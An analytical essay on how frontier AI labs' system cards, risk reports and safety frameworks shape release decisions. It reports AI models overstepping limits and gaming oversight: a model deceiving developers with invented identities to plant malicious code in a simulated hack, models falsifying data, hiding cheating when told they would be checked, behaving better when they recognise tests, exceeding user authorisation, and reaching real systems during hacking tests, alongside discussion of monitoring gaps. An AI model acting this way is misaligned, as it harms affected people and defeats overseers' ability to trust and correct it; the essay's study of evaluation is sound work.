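Test results can begin to affect decisions if a company later adds a threshold. Google DeepMind introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Two months later, in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed both manipulation and loss of control against critical levels. A bad result in either area can now trigger the rules in the company's framework,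 which it could not have done a few years ago.

### Results and corrections that came after release

On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, which tests the quality and safety of health advice. Staff had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. The corrected scores came too late to affect the release. The changelog doesn't give the old scores, so the size of the error is hard to judge.

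OpenAI had also revised the alignment section six days after release. It added that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere, and it removed a chart about how models reason about being graded or monitored. These changes didn't alter the main results but gave readers more reason to be careful with them.

Anthropic has corrected its cards after publication too:

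- In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly stated that the company trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It had also trained on public test puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate set that Anthropic had not used in training.
- In February 2026, Anthropic changed a score in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also corrected its description of an earlier commitment, which applied to "all future frontier models" above a certain ability and not to "all future models".
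- In June 2026, it corrected Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication. One test had given the model an unlimited budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and not a limit of a million.
- Also in June, it fixed several charts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that had the wrong model's name on them.

Most of these errors were too small to affect any sensible decision. A tenth of a percentage point doesn't matter unless a model's score is right at a cutoff. The wording of the commitment may matter more than any of the scores, because it determines which later models the commitment covers. Companies deserve some credit for publishing corrections, which also make their errors easier to count than those of companies that don't admit them.

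On 10 February, at least four days after the system card came out, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have finished the analysis before releasing the model, but outsiders couldn't have used the report to question the decision to release it beforehand.

Outside testers may also have too little time to produce evidence that a company can use. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. The result came in time for the release decision, but it would have been a weak reason to release Astra or to hold it back.

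### Bad results that didn't stop a release

The AI Security Institute found some of the most worrying behaviour reported in Astra's system card. It put the model in a simulated hacking test that was very hard to solve and seemed to give it internet access by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects that weren't part of the test. It invented identities to deceive developers, made useful contributions to win their trust, and then tried to get malicious code accepted. No real project was at risk, because other AI models simulated all the responses.

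Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This suggests that explicitly ruling out internet access is a sensible precaution when using the model for security work, although a rate of 1 in 250 could still be serious for a system that runs thousands of tasks.

Astra also sometimes suspected that the environment was fake, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly recognises as simulated, the result is much less alarming. The institute was still running experiments on this when it reported its findings. OpenAI released Astra and doesn't name any change it made in response to this test.

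OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It released the model anyway, mainly on the grounds that Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol on alignment tests. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model with tools. It isn't clear that the finding led to the extra monitoring, which OpenAI attributes partly to its experience of using Astra internally.

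Adding monitoring is a reasonable precaution but an odd response to evidence that monitoring works less well. The monitors also examine what the model does, so they can still catch many harmful actions. OpenAI promises not to accept further deterioration beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned. If it publishes that limit, the next such finding could have a clear consequence.

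A few weeks later, OpenAI launched dots despite a weakness that grew with longer use. Testers gave the agents a series of tasks and checked whether the agents went beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A moderate violation might be carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. OpenAI saw no severe violations. The longer runs had twelve tasks in total, and people who use an always-on agent will often give it more.

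Other developers have released models after similar findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. According to ConductAtlas, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and Google kept its existing safeguards active. Both decisions may have been right, since a risk can rise and still be acceptable. It is harder to tell how far the risk could have risen before either company changed its plans.

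### Three recent reports compared

The table compares the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon. For Claude Opus 5, it covers Anthropic's finding on known weapons and the behaviour tests in the card's summary. For Argon, it covers the assessments under Google's framework and the restrictions that Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September. Some responses to bad results come from the companies' frameworks, not the reports.

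| Model | Tests | Stated bar | Response to a bad result | Timing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Difficult requests from real use | "our safety bar", no figure | None given | Before release | Nothing named |
| Astra | Prompt injection | Comparison with earlier models | None given | Before release | Older tests dropped as "saturated" |
| Astra | Health advice | Comparison with earlier models | None given | Scores corrected 19 days after release | Nothing named |
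| Astra | Alignment | Mostly comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | A "blocking" evaluation can stop internal use | Before release; text revised six days after | Made OpenAI "confident in still deploying" |
| Astra | Ease of monitoring | "a limit", no figure | No further decline without new evidence of alignment | Before release | Release went ahead with wider monitoring |
| Astra | Jailbreaks | Severity criteria, no pass mark | "rapid-remediation process" | Before and after release | New protections |
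| Astra | Biology, High level | Four scores | High safeguards | Before release | Nothing; "keep High safeguards" |
| Astra | Biology, Critical level | Four preliminary scores | Halt until adequate safeguards are specified | Before release | Nothing; rating stayed at High |
| Astra | Hacking | Written definition, no score | Halt until adequate safeguards are specified | Before release | "our strongest safeguards yet" |
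| Astra | AI self-improvement | "indicative threshold", no figure in the text | Tighter security | Before release | Nothing; below High |
| Claude Opus 5 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Written threshold | At least ASL-3 protections | Reported with release | Nothing; same protections as Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Harmful requests and election integrity | Comparison with earlier models | None given in the summary | Reported with release | Nothing named in the summary |
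| Gemini 4 Argon | Weapons, hacking and manipulation | Critical Capability Levels | Safety case before broad release | Report dated October, after access limits began | Access limited at first over "safety concerns" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Loss of control | Critical and tracked levels | Safety case at certain levels | Report dated October | Found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research |

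Only the two groups of biology tests for Astra have both published cutoff scores and a response specified in OpenAI's framework. Yet the biology tests for the High level had very little chance of changing the outcome. The hacking tests have no published cutoff for the Critical level, but they had by far the largest effect, because they led OpenAI to delay Astra and strengthen its safeguards. A published cutoff is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to affect a decision. It mainly lets outsiders check whether the company acted consistently.

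Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 in behaviour tests but left the consequences for deployment open. It found that Opus 5 handled long conversations about as safely as Opus 4.8 and had fewer failures on election integrity. However, Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests on claude.ai better with safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model before a conversation. This result supports keeping those instructions and is useful to customers who use the model without them.

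The structure of Google's report should make decisions easier to trace. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google describes the threats, assesses the model against a critical level and states a conclusion. It lists some "additional static evaluations" for weapons separately from the assessments of critical and tracked levels. These evaluations may inform the overall assessment, but the framework's rules presumably don't depend on them directly.

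### Tests that did change something

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is an example of a reassuring result with a large effect. Both models belong to the same family as Astra, so OpenAI had good reason to suspect that they might be Critical too. It tested them on the recent browser flaws that it had used for Astra. Astra had succeeded 31.5% of the time, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna never succeeded. GPT-6 Sol was also not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the other hacking tests.

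OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found enough evidence to recommend treating both models as below Critical. OpenAI then gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. If the two models had matched Astra's results, OpenAI would have had to treat them as Critical and show that their safeguards were good enough for that level.

Tests can also change a product shortly before launch. Red-teamers tried to trick dots into leaking data or acting without permission, for example by posing as a user's coworkers. In response, OpenAI changed the rules for when an agent must ask for approval, then repeated some of the attacks. The new rules fixed the problems in the retested scenarios, even when the user had told the agent never to ask. OpenAI judged the remaining weaknesses too hard to exploit to justify holding back the launch.

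Other results influence the next model. OpenAI changed Astra's training to address areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much, which it presumably found through testing. On severe biology requests, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra. The share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse fell slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%. A test that had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's release may therefore have had a considerable effect on Astra.

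OpenAI designed one of its new tests to guide its own security work. It gave models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain them. Astra broke through in 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. Astra succeeded against four of the five runtimes (programs that run other code) but only five of the 14 programs that read files. OpenAI can use this pattern to decide where to strengthen its first layer of defence, whether or not the total score crosses a threshold.

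Google's decision to limit access to Argon may be another case. Google gave safety as its reason, which makes the decision easier to interpret than the later limits on Gemini 4 Carbon. But the safety concern could have come from a high score on a hacking test, weak safeguards or a general wish to be careful with a new model. Google would have needed to find out different things before widening access, depending on which it was.

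### What public reports leave out

Outsiders can easily underrate a company's tests because they can't see what it would have done after a different result. For instance, the biology tests for the Critical level changed no decision about Astra, but if the model had beaten all four cutoffs, OpenAI would probably have investigated further and might have delayed the release.

The documents also omit much of the reasoning behind decisions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that the evidence most critical to a decision may stay inside the company. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on Astra is one example. "Nothing named" in the table therefore means the company doesn't identify a change, though staff may well have made one.

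A system card also describes mainly the finished model. OpenAI mentions that it ran one of its biology tests on several unfinished versions, and it probably did the same with other tests. If an early version did badly and staff retrained it, the final card might report only a good score, with no sign that the test had changed anything. A company may also credit a test with a safeguard that it had already decided to add. OpenAI might have done this if it had presented its wider monitoring of Astra purely as a response to the finding about the model's reasoning.

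## Decisions that no available test supports

A company sometimes has to make a decision without adequate evidence, and that decision may still be right. A company that can't measure a risk can't avoid deciding, because carrying on as before is also a choice. Better tests would help with some of these decisions, but others depend partly on values, which tests can't determine.

### Whether AI has automated AI research

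Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research because models that speed up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

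Evidence on whether models could replace researchers was very limited at first. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

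By August Anthropic had a better test, CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Model 2, which Anthropic was using only internally, scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

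Publishing the 85% mark lets outsiders see how far away Anthropic thinks its models are. But a model could pass 85% by finding the causes of known problems and still be unable to do the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing what to work on. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

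The doubling criterion looks easier to measure. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, which together make training 9 times as effective. Two years at that pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if an 81-fold improvement happens in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

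This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, which is itself hard to measure. Anthropic's staff merge far more code than they used to, but METR (2026) warned in a July note that AI may write wordier code, or code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as what people wrote before. If a team's output rises from 100 units to 300, but each extra unit is worth a tenth as much, the value of its work rises by only 20%. In a survey, METR (2026) therefore asked people separately how much AI increased the speed of their work and how much it increased the value.

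### What progress would have been without AI

To apply the doubling criterion, Anthropic has to compare actual progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Nobody can observe the first rate, and the second depends on which years count as free of such help.

AI could double the rate of progress without changing the trend, if research were getting harder and progress would otherwise have halved. Anthropic decided in July that this wouldn't count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. Progress could also suddenly double for another reason, such as people inventing a better technique. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models'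 abilities grew roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models.

The most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that since October 2025 its models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had climbed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With the example's ninefold baseline, that interval would correspond to a 27-fold to roughly 470-fold improvement a year. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

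METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, and doubling that would take 2.36 times the old rate. The central estimate of 1.9 would then fall short of Anthropic's threshold, although the interval includes 2.36. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

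Readers can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a reasonable aim, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could worsen the risk METR was assessing, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts had differed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report added that the speedup plausibly exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic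 risk from the models in use in July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's share prospectus, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

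Crossing the threshold calls for several projects but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The projects include ambitious security research and comprehensive logging and analysis of AI development inside the company. Anthropic had already finished one of them in October, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That project had a clear test, which was whether the system found at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounties.

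Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's own capability index had risen steadily, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published in The News International on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Both statements could be true if research had become harder and AI was making up the difference. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October report.

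Developers could produce better evidence by choosing an index, a baseline period and a formula before they see the results, and letting outside evaluators publish the answer. They could also withhold their newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks and compare the value of what each team produced. This would measure AI's effect on a team much better than a staff survey does. But it would miss effects that spread across the company, such as a discovery by one team that helps all the others, so some uncertainty about the overall pace would remain.

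### Whether the benefits justify the risk

In each risk report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The February report's contents list shows about four pages on benefits, covering the company's strategy and some examples. The overall risk assessment and the decision that the benefits justified the risks together take up less than a page. The August report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company.

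The benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier could justify almost any release, because they come from the company's existence rather than from a particular model. They therefore don't help anyone decide whether to release a model now, wait six weeks for better filters, or offer it only to vetted users.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. Security teams have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These benefits are real, but the benefit of releasing a new model is only what it adds to what people could already do with older models or competitors' products. If an older model would have found 30,000 of the flaws, the new one added about 3,000.

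The risk is even harder to estimate. Suppose a release would save 1,000 lives but could contribute to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 10 lives if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and 10,000 lives if it is one in a thousand. The expected loss equals the lives saved when the chance is one in 10,000, and no existing test can measure a probability that small.

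Anthropic describes its risks in words. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it retroactively changed its February rating to "low". Mowshowitz points out that these terms have no strict definitions. Without definitions, nobody can tell whether the change should affect a deployment decision.

To make a stronger case, a company would need to estimate how much more benefit its preferred option offers than the next safest one, and state how large a risk that extra benefit could justify. It could base much of the benefit estimate on customers' results with earlier models and trials of the new one. Tests can give some information about how large a risk is justified, but the company also has to decide how to weigh a near-certain benefit for some people against a small chance of disaster for everyone.

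### Whether competitors' conduct justifies more risk

A developer that considers its own models dangerous may argue that stopping would achieve little because competitors would build similar ones. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also state the benefits of continuing and describe the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

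OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

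Anthropic's earlier policies also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces back to 2023, when Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version of its policy broadened the exception to cover any competitor on course to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think it is better for Anthropic to be open about these limits than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep, although they worry that dropping the pause commitment makes unsafe releases more likely. Their argument for openness is convincing, but it doesn't show that competitors' conduct justifies the extra risk.

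Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Since its November announcement, this promise has depended largely on what Anthropic knows about other companies. To show that no competitor will soon follow, a company would need to know what its competitors are about to build, but outsiders can test only released models. Anthropic was already using Model 2 in July, before the public learned of it in August, and its competitors presumably have unreleased models too.

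Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' overall protection if it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can contain catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's delay commitments don't cover the most likely case, a strong competitor with weaker protections.

Marginal risk can also mislead in the same way as jailbreak scores that count only what a jailbreak adds. If four companies offer equally dangerous models, each could honestly report a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing all four models would remove the danger.

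The case for not pausing alone also depends on how competitors react when one company slows down. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra while Anthropic kept using Model 2 internally. An AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence if it didn't pause internally, but that is a prediction. Evidence that other companies use a pause to catch up would support the case, and evidence that they slow down as well would make it much weaker. Researchers could study this by comparing companies' training schedules before and after each pause, if the companies shared them.

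An independent body with confidential access to several companies would be better placed than any of the competitors to judge how close each one was to a threshold, and it could report this without revealing how their models work. People might still disagree about whether a company may do something dangerous because someone else would otherwise do it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement in November criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. Better information about competitors would probably change some of their minds, but not all.

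### Whether thieves could steal a model's weights

For its most dangerous capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Williams and Freund explain that this level would protect a model's weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic used to commit to this level itself, but now only recommends it for the whole industry.

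Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its ASL-3 security. In May 2025 it decided that this standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a hostile state. It reasoned that the threat from known biological weapons came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. For automated research, by contrast, it recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

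According to Mowshowitz, the security of Anthropic's weights was still at ASL-3 in August. Three months later, the company said it had met the automated-research threshold. Unless it greatly improved its security in those three months, it doesn't meet its own recommendation for developers that have reached that threshold. In its first roadmap, it had set a target of July 2027 for broad security improvements.

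The usual evidence is a list of controls and the absence of any known theft. The list shows what a company has installed but not whether it would stop a skilled attacker, and a skilled thief might leave no trace. Hiring people to attempt a theft gives better but still limited evidence. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An intelligence agency would also have more time and money than most hired testers.

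These results also go out of date quickly. In the UK government's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few months later, always succeeded. A company whose defences held against attackers using the older model would have learned little about whether they would hold against attackers using the newer one.

Companies could improve the evidence about how secure their model weights are more easily than most of the evidence discussed here. Independent teams could repeatedly try to steal a harmless file that the company protects exactly as it protects its weights. They could start with an ordinary employee's access and use the best available AI models. Government specialists could imitate an attack by a hostile state. The company could publish who tested it, what access they had and whether they succeeded, without revealing how its defences work. The company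 and its critics might still disagree about how much to spend on security, but they would know much more about how well the defences work.

### When to loosen safeguards or withdraw a model

A company that wrongly blocks many biologists has good reason to loosen its filters. To do so safely, it needs to know how much extra harm would follow, but serious harm is too rare to measure directly. Suppose strict filters allow one serious incident a year on average and looser ones would allow two. Even if the company already knew the rate under strict filters, it would need about nine years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

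The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. The 133 million chats in the title would be poor evidence for this decision even if none contained anything dangerous, because contractors doing assigned work are very unlikely to include someone planning an attack.

A company can also change the rule that requires the safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May 2026, it has applied to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Those models might therefore have met the old one.

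Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about, which may be true. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, its test results become much less useful, because nobody can be sure the next threshold will last. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to trigger them.

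Staff could learn more by loosening filters in stages, first for vetted biologists and then for randomly chosen accounts. They could count the dangerous answers reviewers found that the old filters would have blocked. Such answers are more common than attacks, so staff could detect a change much sooner. If the count passed a limit set in advance, they would restore the filters.

Withdrawing a model is harder, since customers may depend on it and some would switch to a competitor's model that is no safer. But FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break a model's safeguards already provide one kind of evidence. A company could promise to restrict or withdraw a model if independent testers could break its safeguards for less than, say, $10,000 and staff couldn't fix the problem within a week. People could dispute the exact amount, but outsiders could check whether the company kept its promise.

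### Models that recognise a test

In many tests of how models tend to behave, the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, so good results may not carry over to real use.

An experiment in Anthropic's August risk report, described by Mowshowitz, shows this effect. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores, then gave it coding tasks designed to tempt models to cheat. When they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated much less, and it often reasoned that the testers wanted it not to cheat. Before this training, the same framing made no significant difference to how much the model cheated. When researchers said they would check for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide its cheating.

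The result shows that a model's belief about being tested can change its behaviour even when the task stays the same. The researchers deliberately trained this model to chase rewards, so the result isn't evidence of how common the problem is in released models.

The effect is harder to measure in ordinary models. Because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, Apollo Research gave little weight to its low rate of falsifying data. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises tests, since it may recognise one without writing that down. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. They could correct for this if they knew what share of tests the model recognised, but they usually don't.

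Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic still argues that this only partly undermines its assessment of how its models behave. Mowshowitz replies that the problem is much worse if a model really is dangerously misaligned, because that model would have the most to gain from behaving well in tests. That seems right, and it means the tests are least reliable for dangerously misaligned models, where reliability matters most.

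Outside review doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but they can't check whether a model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

Developers can also monitor real use. Mowshowitz reports that one of Anthropic's systems checks a quarter of the exchanges in which its most common coding tools might take an important action. Filters then pick out the most worrying cases, and staff read about 50 records a week. The filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests they discarded most of the real problems.

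A model might learn when nobody is monitoring it, just as it might learn to recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some gaps in its monitoring. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output a small random chance of review. If staff reviewed a random 1% of actions and always recognised misbehaviour, a model that misbehaved 100 times would have a 63% chance of being caught. Random review would work well against repeated sabotage but poorly against a single harmful action.

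### Missing evidence and questions of value

A decision depends on values, rather than just lacking evidence, if two people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about it. For example, two people may agree that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe and still disagree about whether anyone should take that chance. Better testing could settle much of an argument about whether a skilled thief could copy a model's weights, because that is a question of fact.

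Most of these decisions involve questions of both fact and value. Whether AI has doubled the pace of research is a factual question, though perhaps nobody can answer it precisely. Society would also have to decide whether to accept that pace, which is a value judgment because faster progress could bring new medicines sooner but leave governments less time to prepare for the dangers.

Evidence can sometimes settle a decision even when people disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose one person would accept a risk of one in 10,000 in return for a model's benefits, and another would accept only one in a million. If good evidence put the risk at one in a thousand, both would oppose the release. If it put the risk at one in 10 million, both would support it. They need to resolve their disagreement only if the risk falls between their limits.

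Companies could state their own limits before testing a model, but that wouldn't give them the right to choose a limit for everyone else. Most people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in a developer's decisions, and many don't use its products. A legislature could set a limit on their behalf, and developers would then have to show that their models were within it.

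## Should evaluations be planned around decisions?

Most of the tests in recent system cards have no stated consequence. A company could avoid this by planning in the opposite order: it would list the decisions it has to make about a model, then choose tests that could change them. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. Testing time and expertise are scarce.
2. A test that can't change which option a company chooses is worth nothing to that decision.
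3. Companies can state their decisions, and the rules for making them, before they test.
4. Stating them doesn't spoil the tests.
5. So testing should start from decisions.

The claim about worthless tests is true by definition, but it applies to only one decision at a time. The conclusion about testing in general follows from it only if tests have no other important use.

### How scarce testing time is

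Some kinds of testing are becoming much faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares the company's automated system for finding jailbreaks with participants in its bug bounties between April and September 2026. Both tried to get answers to eight questions past three generations of Anthropic's filters for biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and it took one or two days rather than weeks or months. When a test needs only some computing time, a company may as well run it without asking which decision it will inform.

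The tests that most closely resemble real danger still need people who are in short supply. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, and the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were out of date by the time it was published. A company with one biosecurity team may have to choose between running another such trial and thoroughly attacking its own filters. It should choose to attack the filters if it will keep its strictest ones whatever the trial's result.

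For similar reasons, Anthropic stopped routinely checking whether the data and rewards in the later stages of training were consistent with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. Staff had examined samples and found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. Stopping was a reasonable way to save staff time, though staff would also have found nothing new if the check had the same blind spots as the existing reviews.

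*model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers save effort by using easy tests while a model is far from danger, as long as they are running the full test properly by the time a model crosses the threshold. This fits the invented release decision, where a test was most valuable near the break-even point. Limited resources are therefore a good reason to plan expensive tests around decisions, but a weaker reason to plan automated tests that way.

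### Who else uses the results

People other than developers also make decisions about AI. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists several uses for tests besides directly preventing a catastrophe. Test results can be used to improve the science of AI, to warn people that their jobs may soon be automated, and to give governments shared evidence when they debate regulation. Someone who funds a public benchmark of hacking may have these uses in mind. A score on the benchmark could persuade a sceptical legislator that AI systems can hack, even though it won't help a developer decide what to do next week.

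The UK's Zero Energy test probably came too late to affect the release of either Astra model, but it gave other organisations a reason to strengthen their networks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could inform a government's decision about the whole industry even if none of the four companies changed its plans.

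Defenders of the argument can reply that these are decisions too, so the plan should include them. A tester who hopes to inform a regulator can list the regulator's options and the result that would favour each one. Knowing who will use the results also makes it easier to report the right details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls good reporting a prerequisite for informed decision-making.

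The reply works less well for basic research, because nobody can foresee all its uses. Research on why models behave as they do deserves funding even if no decision depends on it. But a company shouldn't present such research as evidence for a release unless it can explain how a different result would have affected that release.

### Dangers that nobody listed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Nine days later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Staff had run the tests to measure how well models could hack, and those scores wouldn't have revealed that some of the victims were real.

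A serious objection to planning all evaluations around decisions is that the formula for a test's value assigns no value to finding a danger that nobody has imagined. The formula needs a list of possible results and a probability for each, and nobody has either for such a danger. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to grow, because AI systems may have very different abilities from people. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts miss.

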